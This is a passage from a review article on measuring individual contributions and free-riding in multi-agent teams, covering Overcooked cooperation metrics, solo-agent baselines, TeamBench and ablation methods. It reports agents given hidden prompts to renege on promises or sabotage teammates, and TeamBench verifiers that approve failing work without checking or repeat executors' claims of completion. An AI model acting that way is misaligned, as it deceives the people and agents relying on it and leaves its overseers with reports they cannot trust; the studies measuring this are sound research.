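Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by deviating at any point in the sequence. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the team reaches the threshold. The proof assumes that every output meets a minimum quality above zero, and that cost rises with quality at an increasing rate. The bonus and the penalty must also be large enough, and ρ/n must exceed the cost of one more unit of quality.

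That last condition is the reverse of the public-goods dilemma, where the shared return of 0.4 per token is less than the 1 the player gives up. If players got back more than 1 for each token, they would give without a bonus. The bonus still matters for agents early in the sequence, whose work affects the final answer only if later agents use it.

The minimum quality assumed in the proof also guarantees by itself that every contribution is positive. Liang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that language models don't return empty answers, but the solver that trained with a planner on mathematics learned to return them.

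The experiments used three small models in this order: SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each agent had its own controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that guided how its model wrote. When each agent saw only the previous output, the team scored 75% on MMLU, 95% on GSM8K and 67.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. When agents saw everything, the team scored 69%, 93% and 73.8%. The best single model on each test scored 70%, 92% and 72.6%, so neither version of the team beat the best single model on all three tests.

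Turning the mechanism off lowered GSM8K accuracy by 14 to 21 points, but most of the gain from having it on made up for accuracy lost by putting the models in a sequence. Without the mechanism, a team of three Qwen models scored only 74% or 77%, while one Qwen model working alone scored 92%. Switching the whole mechanism on or off also doesn't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of training.

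These scores don't show whether the first two agents contributed anything either. The strongest model usually went last and could have answered most questions alone. When the smallest model went last, MMLU accuracy fell to between 44% and 56%.

An agent can also get the full reward for very little work by copying a correct answer from the agent before it, because the reward depends on output quality. The proof rules this out by assuming that better output always takes more work, which is false for an agent that can read the answer.

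## Cooking teams that score well without cooperating

Researchers often test cooperation with a simplified two-player version of the cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for this purpose in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). To make a soup, the players carry three onions to a pot, one at a time. The soup cooks for 20 time steps, and then a player has to fetch a dish, fill it and take it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, whichever player did the work. Carroll and colleagues used the points earned in 400 time steps "as a proxy for coordination ability".

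That proxy works better in some kitchens than in others. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room. One player has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so neither can make a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, both players can walk around a central counter to reach everything. Passing onions across it saves walking, but one player can do every job. If a fast player makes six soups and its partner makes one, the team gets 140 points, the same as if they had made all seven together.

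One player can score quite well alone. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing for about 1,200 steps and discarded games that scored less than one person could roughly earn alone, which they put at 180 points (nine soups) in the Counter Circuit kitchen and 280 in Asymmetric Advantages. In the second kitchen, one of their trained agents "lets the human model do most of the hard work", where the human model is a program trained to imitate people's play. Other agents had learned to use only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

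Newer versions of the game still include both types of kitchen. In *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), one model controls both players, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35% of the orders. *DuoCook* scores the pair as a whole, so a reader can't tell how the two players divided the work.

### Counting the actions that help a teammate

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of cooperation called constructive interdependence. It counts the times one player's action makes possible an action that the other then takes. This is narrower than the influence measures from StarCraft, which can reward an agent for changing the world in ways that help nobody.

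To find these pairs of actions, Biswas and colleagues list what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what becomes true afterwards (its effects). Two actions by different players form a pair if

effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

In words, the receiver's action requires what the giver's action made true. Suppose Green and Blue are playing in Counter Circuit.

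| Step | Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green puts an onion on the counter | Green has an onion | There is an onion on the counter |
| 2 | Blue picks up the onion | There is an onion on the counter | Blue has an onion |
| 3 | Blue puts the onion in the pot | Blue has an onion | The onion is in the pot |

Steps 1 and 2 form a pair. Steps 2 and 3 are linked in the same way, but they don't count because Blue takes both.

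The pair is constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves, Green doesn't get the onion back in the same state, and Blue hasn't held it before. Without the last two conditions, two players could raise their score by passing one onion back and forth before cooking it. In the rest of this section, "exchange" means a constructive pair.

### Points and exchanges in teams of people and agents

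Biswas and colleagues tested four types of agent: FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. Each type's developers had produced a varied set of partners and trained the agent to earn points with them, so that it would play well with strangers. The researchers recruited five people for a pilot and 31 for the main study, in which each person played 16 one-minute rounds. The table gives averages for teams of one person and one agent. An ignored offer is an item that the person put on a counter and the agent didn't use.

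| Agent | Points, Counter Circuit | Exchanges | Offers ignored (%) | Points, Forced Coordination | Exchanges | Offers ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37 |

In Counter Circuit, COLE's teams served nearly four soups and made about two exchanges per round. Passing every onion would have taken three exchanges per soup. The correlation between points and exchanges was only 0.19 in this kitchen, compared with 0.81 in Forced Coordination.

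The high correlation in Forced Coordination comes mostly from the kitchen's layout. Each 20-point soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side, which takes four exchanges. Dividing the points in the table by five gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the numbers of exchanges that Biswas and colleagues counted. The team score is therefore a good measure of cooperation in this kitchen.

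When agents played Counter Circuit with a human model, higher scores did not always come with more exchanges. HSP earned 160 points with 4.5 exchanges, while COLE earned 100 points with 7.5. MEP appears to be a stronger example, with 140 points and 1.05 exchanges, but its exchange figures for both kitchens are identical to those from its games with a copy of itself, which may be a copying error.

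Scores did reveal some failures to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted player that kept putting onions on the counter for them. HSP and FCP ignored every offer, and their teams scored 0. COLE ignored 89% of offers and its team scored 36, while MEP ignored 76% and its team scored 43.

The rates of ignored offers probably overstate how uncooperative the agents were, because a person who puts down an onion just to free their hands also counts as making an offer. But agents ignored far fewer offers in Forced Coordination, so they could apparently use a partner's items when there was no other way to make soup.

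In Counter Circuit, people mildly agreed that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, with an average rating of 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on people's impressions. The rating could also mean that the measure of cooperation is too narrow, since a partner that fills the other pot or keeps out of the way is helping without exchanging anything.

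### When working separately is the better plan

A team can be efficient even when its players depend little on each other. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, generated many Overcooked kitchens and looked at how two players divided the work in each. In some, each player had a pot nearby. The players worked independently, did about equal amounts and scored highly because neither had to wait for the other. In others, everything the team needed lay along a narrow corridor, and the best joint plan was for the player in the corridor to do all the work.

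A team could make no exchanges in either type of kitchen, but both players are busy in the first and one is idle in the second. Counting the onions, dishes and orders that each player handles, as Fontaine and colleagues did, would distinguish the two cases. Determining whether the idle player should have helped would also require a comparison with the best joint plan. When 27 people played with a robot that ran the same program in every kitchen, the layout alone significantly affected how evenly each person and the robot shared the onions and orders.

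Counter Circuit is a harder case because passing onions should save time there. But Biswas and colleagues also trained three of the agent types with a bonus for exchanges, and those agents made more exchanges but scored about the same. If passing onions were much more efficient, their scores should have risen too. These experiments were preliminary, and the agents may have passed onions clumsily. The low counts are good evidence that the players rarely passed things to each other, but weak evidence that this lowered their scores or that anyone was idle.

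Cooking agents can learn to be idle. In Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, two agents shared a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, but each lost 0.2 for every move it made and 2 for a collision. This gave each agent a reason to free-ride. Standard training always ended with one agent avoiding movement while its partner earned the reward for both.

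Pairing agents from different training runs exposed the idle ones. An idle agent scored well with one that worked, but two idle agents scored poorly together, so a grid of scores for all the pairings looked like a checkerboard.

Qu and colleagues removed the free-riding by training each agent to cope with a partner that might be unreliable. They explain the idea with a simpler game, in which both players receive 1 if at least one works, and a player who works loses 0.4. A player who works therefore gets 0.6 whatever the partner does. A player who idles gets *q* on average, where *q* is the chance that the partner works, so idling is better only if the partner works more than 60% of the time. An agent that prepares for a less reliable partner will do the work itself. In the cooking task, this training also raised the pair's reward.

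### Do teammates notice a bad member?

Heo and colleagues, whose four-player kitchen appeared at the start, tested whether a team can detect a bad member from the inside. They ran 720 episodes: 30 for each combination of three kitchens, four types of team and two sets of instructions. One type of team was healthy. In the others, a hidden prompt made Player 2, who carries tomatoes, misbehave in one of three ways:

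- The Reneger agrees in chat to do a job, then does a different one.
- The Misallocator, the carrier described at the start, takes over its teammates' jobs as well as doing its own.
- The Disruptor keeps to its role and its word, but leaves ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

All the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The table gives results with the milder instructions, under which healthy teams served 7.4 soups on average.

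| Measure | Reneger | Misallocator | Disruptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soups served | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Action step at first detection (out of 250) | 47 | 42 | 77 |
| Teams that named Player 2 (%) | 90 | 88 | 97 |
| Named Player 2 and described the fault (%) | 61 | 54 | 31 |
| Also gave an instruction (%) | 12 | 20 | 13 |

Healthy teams' soup counts typically varied by about two between games, so a single game's count would rarely be enough to detect a Reneger or a Misallocator.

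The naming rates are less impressive than they look, because the agents' instructions told them to address one specific player by name. Heo and colleagues coded messages only from teams with a bad member, so it isn't known how often agents in a team without one would have blamed Player 2. An automatic detector also prompted the agents to speak when, for example, a pot stalled or a player got stuck, though it didn't tell them the cause.

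Describing the fault was harder. Teammates could easily check a Reneger's broken promise against the kitchen and write "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes." With a Disruptor, they saw that slices were missing but not that Player 2 had left the ingredients in the wrong place several steps earlier. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request without adding information.

#### Naming the culprit and the fault together

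Teams recovered best when a single message named the culprit, Player 2, and described the fault. Reneger teams that sent such a message served an average of 6.4 soups. Those that named Player 2 without describing the fault in the same message served about 4.8, a figure calculated from the published averages. The same calculation gives 6.4 versus 5.9 for Misallocator teams and 5.0 versus 4.6 for Disruptor teams.

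These are correlations, and a team that is already playing well may find it easier to work out what has gone wrong. The Reneger teams that also gave an instruction averaged 8.7 soups, more than the healthy teams. There were only about 11 such teams, and a message that only repaired the damage shouldn't have raised their scores above those of healthy teams, so chance or better play probably explains some of the difference.

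The hidden prompt fixed Player 2's behaviour, so no message could change it. "Correction" in this experiment means that the other three players reorganised around Player 2. In Reneger teams, 48% of the correcting messages announced that the speaker would change its own plan, often to cover the missing work. Covering helps the soup count but makes it less useful for finding a free-rider, because the score falls less when teammates cover well.

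#### The cost of watching closely

The stricter instructions told agents to name the responsible player, describe the fault and give an order. Over 30 episodes per condition, these instructions raised the Disruptor teams' output from 2.7 soups to 4.8 and the Misallocator teams' from 5.0 to 6.5, but made no difference to Reneger teams. Healthy teams' output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Their members blamed each other for ordinary delays, and both the accuser and the accused had to stop work to deal with the accusation.

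At face value, the stricter instructions raise the average score only if more than about 59% of teams contain a Disruptor, because they add 2.1 soups in teams with one and lose 3 in teams without. The gain may also be much smaller. In the larger set of episodes in the table, Disruptor teams make 4.7 soups under the milder instructions and 4.8 under the stricter ones. The loss in teams without a Disruptor is large in both sets of figures.

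None of the planted agents was idle, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether teammates notice a passive member. A small pilot suggests that the member's role would affect how quickly they notice. Teammates took 72 to 77 steps to detect the Disruptor when it was one of the two carriers, who have work from the start. They took 138 steps when it was the slicer and 118 when it was the cook, who must both wait for ingredients and may help elsewhere in the meantime. An agent that did nothing in either of these roles would at first look like it was waiting for ingredients.

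## Coding and discussion teams compared with one agent working alone

A solo baseline is the simplest check for free-riding in a team. The best member works alone with the same tools and budget. If it scores as well as the team, the others added nothing to the result.

### How large a budget the lone agent needs

A team usually uses far more compute than one agent that answers once. For example, four agents that each write three messages call the model 12 times. With the same compute, a lone agent could think for longer, or answer 12 times and take a majority vote. Majority voting did about as well as debate in most of the earlier comparisons.

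*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing a team with a single agent when their budgets differ. Suppose a team scores 80% using 100,000 tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. If one agent also scores 80% with 50,000 tokens, the team has gained nothing, and the budgets don't need to match exactly to show this. If the agent scores 70% with 50,000 tokens, the comparison is inconclusive, because the agent might have reached 80% with another 50,000. The teammates can be credited only if the lone agent uses at least as many tokens as the team and still scores lower.

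Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of those its lead disappeared against several independent answers combined. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the lead may disappear less often in the literature as a whole.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a lone agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts, giving each the same total number of thinking tokens. With 500 tokens, the lone agent scored 39.0% and the best kind of team scored 38.0%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. With 100 tokens, the best team led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela point out that so few tokens produce no useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, though, two kinds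 of Gemini 2.5 Pro team beat the lone agent by 6 points on one set of questions. The token totals may not really have been equal there, because a single call to Gemini showed much less reasoning than the researchers had requested.

They also give a theoretical argument for the lone agent. Let C be everything it can read, M the messages that team members write on the basis of C, and Y the correct answer. Then

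I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models overlook things in long texts, and a team that divides or filters the text may then catch up.

The argument also depends on the lone agent seeing everything. If team members hold different facts, talking can give each of them new information, although they may still use it badly. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies of a small model each saw part of the evidence and got 18.2% of questions right after debating. One copy that read all the evidence got 92.5% right.

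### TeamBench: a planner, an executor and a verifier

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared lone agents with teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier, mostly on software and data tasks. Its 851 task templates produce 931 versions. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit the code. The executor edits the code and runs commands, but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs, and decides whether the work passes. An automatic grader then checks the result separately.

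Most systems assign roles through a prompt, so nothing stops a verifier from rewriting the code. TeamBench runs each role in its own container, a sealed-off environment with only the files and tools that role may use. No single agent can do all three jobs: read the full requirements, edit the code and approve the result.

The researchers ran about 150 trials with each arrangement. Teams with prompt-only roles passed 42.7% of the time and teams with enforced roles 40.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The pass rates didn't reflect a large change in who was doing the work: verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times with prompt-only roles and 72 times with enforced ones. Enforcement didn't make the agents keep to their roles overall. Executors did the planner's job more often (416 times, up from 261), and the average share of turns in which an agent strayed from its role hardly changed,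 from 6.4% to 6.2%.

#### Half a point on average

In the main comparison with a lone agent, every agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the score was the share of the grader's checks that the work passed. Over 155 tasks, the team averaged 0.5 points more than the lone agent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Kim and colleagues then sorted the tasks into five equal groups by the lone agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the lone agent in the group where the lone agent had done worst, and about 9 points lower in the group where the lone agent had done best. They suggest that planning helps an agent that would otherwise make no progress, while a verifier's interventions can spoil work that is nearly right.

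They give one example in which the team did better than the lone agent and one in which the verifier made the team do worse. In the first task, a program written in several languages wouldn't build, and only the requirements specified which of three file layouts was correct. The lone agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build and scored 0.45. The team scored 1.00 because the planner passed along the right layout and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build. The second task involved a bug in the web framework Django. The verifier demanded an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke an existing test while adding it. That team scored 0.25, compared with 0.33 for a team without a verifier.

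However, some of the 24.7-point difference would appear even if teams and lone agents were equally good at every task, because luck affects each run. The tasks on which the lone agent did worst will include some where it was unlucky, and a team will tend to do better on those. The reverse happens on the tasks where the lone agent did best. Luck clearly matters in TeamBench, since 28.9% of team-task pairs in another TeamBench experiment changed between pass and fail across repeated runs. Sorting the tasks by one set of solo runs and measuring the team's gain against another set would remove this effect.

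A separate comparison of 13 models on 90 tasks included a lone agent that saw only the executor's brief. The table shows the share of tasks that six of the models passed.

| Model | One agent, full requirements (%) | One agent, brief only (%) | Team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 27.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 31.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
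| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8 | 25.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.9 | 25.6 |

Teamwork seems to add 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a lone Sonnet with only the brief did just as well as the team. Extra information shouldn't make an agent so much worse, so something about the full solo set-up probably held several models back. Only three of the 13 models did better as a team than in the better of their two solo conditions, and two of those three gained only one or two tasks. (Taking the better of two scores favours the lone agent slightly.)

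### Verifiers that approve without checking

To study the verifiers, Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three models to the three roles on 25 tasks. Of the runs, 1,083 had both a verdict from the verifier and a result from the grader.

| | Verifier approved | Verifier rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passed the work | 285 | 20 |
| Grader failed the work | 384 | 394 |

Verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that failed the grader. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Of all the work they approved, 57% failed. Their rejections were much more reliable, as 95% of the work they rejected also failed the grader.

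Another 942 runs had no valid verdict because of technical errors, timeouts or verifiers that never gave one. Counting all of them as correct rejections lowers the approval rate for failing work to 22.3%, but this is generous because a verifier that gives no verdict hasn't checked anything either.

Some verifiers approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence, so they were idle agents. Others copied the executor's claim that the job was finished. In the 155-task comparison, removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, while adding a planner to a team without one raised it by 2.4 points.

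The verifier's role made it hard to check work well, because the verifier couldn't run the code and had to rely on the executor's logs. The grader also failed any submission that missed a single check, so some of the work the verifier wrongly approved was presumably close to correct.

In 11 sessions, teams of people filled the same three roles and afterwards rated the verifier's value at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The other two ratings were almost as high, at 3.72 for the executor's efficiency and 3.69 for early planning. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier role is worthwhile and that language models perform it badly.

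The human verifiers' record doesn't support such a clear contrast. They approved all 11 submissions, but none passed every check when the researchers later ran the grader, although a few may have passed originally because the later grading couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests. On average, the submissions satisfied 60% of the checks. In another 17 sessions, one person verified the work of an AI planner and an AI executor. These verifiers approved 16 submissions, of which the grader passed at most four. Half of these sessions lasted about three minutes or less. The participants' ratings therefore measured how useful checking seemed to them, which can differ greatly from how well anyone checked.

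### When weaker members pull the team down

Comparing a team with one agent working alone can also show that members are making the result worse. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (ICML, 2026) gave teams of four agents four rounds of open discussion, followed by a majority vote.

Two of the tasks came from research on human groups. The agents had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a yacht fire at sea. One agent received the official experts' reasoning about every item. The teams' rankings were 79% further from the official ranking than that agent's on the Moon task and 56% further on the sea task.

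A team could fall short because it doesn't know which member is the expert, or because it knows and doesn't defer. Pappu and colleagues separated these explanations by telling teams which member was the expert. The teams' errors were still 82% and 59% larger than the expert's, so naming the expert made no useful difference, and failure to defer must explain nearly all of the shortfall. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the Moon list, and a teammate proposed eighth place as a compromise. If three of four agents put an item in fifth place and the fourth correctly puts it in 13th, averaging their rankings puts it in seventh, six places too high.

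On the Moon task, teams did worse when their members proposed more compromises and better when they deferred more. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. These agents were the opposite of free-riders, since their teams would have done better if they had contributed less. Compromising did, however, limit the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the ranking. The teams in these ranking tasks ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models by late 2026.

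Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, some of which included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Team (%) | Team that knew whom to trust (%) | Best single member (%) | At least one member right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
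| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Those figures use the last column, which counts a question as correct if any member got it right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this gives a shortfall of (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41%, although the best single member scored only 29%. Compared with the best single member, the teams were within two points on four benchmarks and clearly worse only on MATH-500.

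Luck can also raise the scores in the last column. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them is right 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴).

The benchmark results also differ on deference. The third column shows the team's scores when the researchers told it which agent had the most expertise on each question, based on who had answered it correctly. This information isn't available in real use because it depends on knowing the answers. Providing it recovered 12 of the 16 points between the team and the last column on MATH-500, and 9 of about 11 on SimpleQA. Pappu and colleagues conclude that failing to use the expert is the main problem. That is convincing for the survival tasks, but on three of the five benchmarks, failing to find the expert accounted for more of the gap than failing to use them.

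### A solo score above which teams seldom help

The TeamBench results suggested that teams help least where a lone agent already does well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study also led by Yubin Kim, looked for the point at which this happens. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. The lone agent had the same tools, instructions and total number of steps as the teams. The table gives averages across models, with a few figures calculated from percentage changes.

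| Benchmark | One agent (%) | Best team design (%) | Worst team design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |

Relative to the lone agent, the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse, with an average change of −0.3%.

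The Minecraft task shows that a team can be busy and still gain nothing from most of its members. To make a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted it. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two were redundant, and they hurt the team because its members had to share a fixed number of steps. Financial analysis was much easier to divide, since separate agents could study the news, company filings and operations at the same time.

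Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the benefit of a larger team depends on the solo score:

effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × P

Here P is the lone agent's score, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which they convert to a solo score of about 45%. Above that score, they expect adding agents to do more harm than good.

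The exact crossing point is fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other number fixed, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The table also has an exception in office tasks, where the best team design improved on a 62.9% solo score. A low solo score doesn't guarantee a gain either, as the command-line tasks show.

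The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that in 94% of test cases on bug fixing and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help. The paper describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a design, not a universal principle. That seems fair, especially as the study's models are no longer the strongest available.

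The comparison matched the number of steps but not the number of tokens. The design that did best on financial analysis, in which one agent directs the others, used nearly four times as many tokens as a lone agent on average across tasks. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, the losses in Minecraft are therefore solid evidence against those teams. The gain in financial analysis is less certain, because a lone agent with the same number of tokens might have closed part of the gap.

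### Talking to each other instead of the host

Members can also make a team less effective by taking up each other's time. *The Cost of Coordination* compared single ChatGPT-4o agents with pairs on situation puzzles, in which the solver explains a strange scene by questioning a host who knows the answer. The pairs asked about a wider range of things but solved the puzzles less accurately. Their questions were as good as the single agents', but they asked the host fewer because they spent time talking to each other.

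The lost questions accounted for 47% of the pairs' disadvantage. The other 53% remained after allowing for the number and quality of questions, which suggests that the pairs were also worse at putting the clues together. Doubling the time raised the number of questions for both pairs and lone agents, but the pairs stayed proportionally as far behind. A pair can fall behind in this way even when both members are working, and a log of their messages could look like close cooperation.

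### Matching the best member

A team that only matches its best member has gained nothing overall from the others, but that doesn't show that any member was idle. If a planner adds 5 points and a verifier loses 5, the team scores the same as if both had done nothing. Something similar happened in TeamBench, where the planner helped a little, the verifier did harm, and the team finished half a point ahead of the lone agent.

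Beating the lone agent doesn't show that every member contributed either. If one of the three financial researchers had done nothing, the other two might still have covered more material than a single agent. Some tasks have no solo score to compare with, such as the Overcooked kitchen where neither player can make a soup alone. In all these cases, finding out who contributed requires changing one member at a time while the rest of the team stays the same.

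## Removing or replacing one agent at a time

The most direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove it, or make it do nothing, and see how far the team score falls. Researchers call this ablation. In a simulated game, they can do this at every step without replaying the game.

### Doing nothing for one step

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, used this idea to score the members of teams trained by reinforcement learning. The Agent Importance of agent *i* is

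Importance(i) = (1/T) × Σ [r(t) − r₋ᵢ(t)]

where r(t) is the team reward at step t, and r₋ᵢ(t) is the reward the team would have received at that step if agent *i* had done nothing while its teammates acted as before. The sum runs over all T steps. An agent that stands still for the whole game scores exactly 0, however well the team does.

Both rewards have to be measured from the same situation, and most simulators can't undo a step. Mahjoub and colleagues therefore copy the simulator once for each agent. The original runs the real actions, and the copies run the same actions except that a different agent does nothing in each. StarCraft II is too hard to copy this way, so they used a lightweight imitation.

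Shapley values average how much an agent adds to every possible group of its teammates, with each group size counting equally. Agent Importance measures this only for the full team, so it is much faster to compute. With 20 agents, it took 0.17 seconds per step, while Shapley values took more than two hours. For teams of two to four agents, the correlation between the two measures was 0.96 or 0.97.

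Two of the games, a foraging game and a simulated warehouse, also record each agent's individual reward, which the agents don't see. Agent Importance correlated strongly with these rewards and usually ranked the agents in the same order. In the foraging game, agents can collect a food item only if their combined level is high enough. When the researchers fixed three agents' levels at 1, 2 and 3, importance rose with level.

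These games suit the measure fairly well, because an agent gets its individual reward as soon as it collects or delivers something. But a one-step comparison misses help whose benefits come later. In the Checkers maze, for instance, the player that eats lemons to clear a path would get a negative score.

Redundancy causes a different error. If two agents together pick up food that either could have collected alone, both get an importance of 0, whereas Shapley values would split the reward equally between them. In one simulated battle, the rankings from Agent Importance and Shapley values matched only about 90% of the time for two units of the same type, compared with nearly 100% for the other units. Mahjoub and colleagues suggest that similarity between agents may explain this.

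### Uneven teams behind a single score

Mahjoub and colleagues then used Agent Importance to investigate puzzling results from an earlier benchmark. On a foraging task with three agents, value decomposition and independent Q-learning did worse when each agent had its own network weights than when the agents shared them. By this measure, a few agents dominated the teams with separate weights, while contributions were more even in teams with shared weights. The game assigns levels and positions at random in every episode, so no agent should be more useful than another in the long run. The imbalance therefore suggests that some agents had learned much less than others.

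The 2017 maze experiments lacked this kind of separate measure, and it fits their finding that sharing weights fixed the lazy-agent problem in Fetch. The team score fell in the uneven teams, but it didn't show which agents were behind.

The second puzzle was that advantage actor-critic, an older algorithm that usually does worse than proximal policy optimisation, beat it at foraging, with a normalised score of 0.97 against 0.85. Mahjoub and colleagues suggest this may be because importance was more uneven among the agents trained with proximal policy optimisation. The evidence for this is thinner, because the comparison comes from one training run on one task, and unequal contributions could be a symptom of poor learning as well as a cause.

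They plotted single runs because different agents may take the leading role in different runs. If agent 1 idles in half the runs and agent 2 idles in the other half, averaging across runs makes both look moderately useful. Lazy agents are therefore easier to find when importance is calculated separately for each run.

An agent with low importance isn't always lazy. The best strategy in one of the battles sacrifices some marines early. They can't affect the reward after they die, so averaging their importance over the whole battle makes them look lazy.

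Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, replace agents' actions with random ones. They train a second set of agents to choose whose actions to randomise at each step. The training encourages this second set to randomise as many actions as possible while keeping the team's total reward close to normal, so the agents whose actions are left unchanged are the important ones. Using total reward means the method can detect delayed effects. The researchers list lazy agents among the problems that importance scores can reveal.

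Replacing an agent's actions with random ones could make a lazy agent look important. If the agent had been idling harmlessly in a corner, its random replacement may wander into a corridor and block a teammate, lowering the team's score. Mahjoub and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of three ways to simulate removing an agent, in which having the agent do nothing came closest to the true Shapley values.

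### Roles the team can't run without

Removing a member from a team of language models changes the messages the remaining members read and the replies they write. The smaller team therefore has to do the whole task again, which takes more compute.

In *Agents that Matter*, published in May 2026, Mingyu Lu and colleagues removed or replaced one agent at a time in teams running on GPT-5.4. The tasks were crafting in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research in a fixed collection of documents, and competitive programming. Some teams had an orchestrator that divided up the work, sent the other agents short messages, decided when to stop and wrote the final answer. It had no tools for the task itself.

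In every team that had an orchestrator, removing it lowered the success rate more than removing any other member. The drop was 16 to 34 percentage points, averaged over all combinations of teammates. But when the researchers kept the orchestrator and ran it on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate changed by between −4 and +3 points.

Without an orchestrator, nobody assigns the work or writes the final answer, so even a team of capable workers scores little or nothing. The removal score therefore reflects how the team is built as well as how well the agent works. Replacing the model keeps the role filled, and the small changes in score suggest that most of these teams didn't need GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator.

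Only the coder in the programming team could edit the program, so removing the coder made success impossible. Replacing the coder's model also lowered success in every team design. The coder's removal score was high partly because no other member had the editing tool, and partly because its work required a good model.

Replacement has its own weakness, because the result depends on the substitute. Replacing a hard-working member with an equally good substitute changes nothing. Across all agents and team designs, 46% of the replacements had a positive effect. A small change is therefore weak evidence of free-riding unless the substitute is clearly worse at that member's job.

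How much an agent appears to contribute also depends on the score used. Lu and colleagues replaced the models in a team of medical agents one at a time. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy on 100 diagnostic questions by 1 point, but the medical ethics score by 8. Someone who measured only diagnosis could easily have mistaken the safety reviewer for a free-rider.

### Asking a language model to imagine the removal

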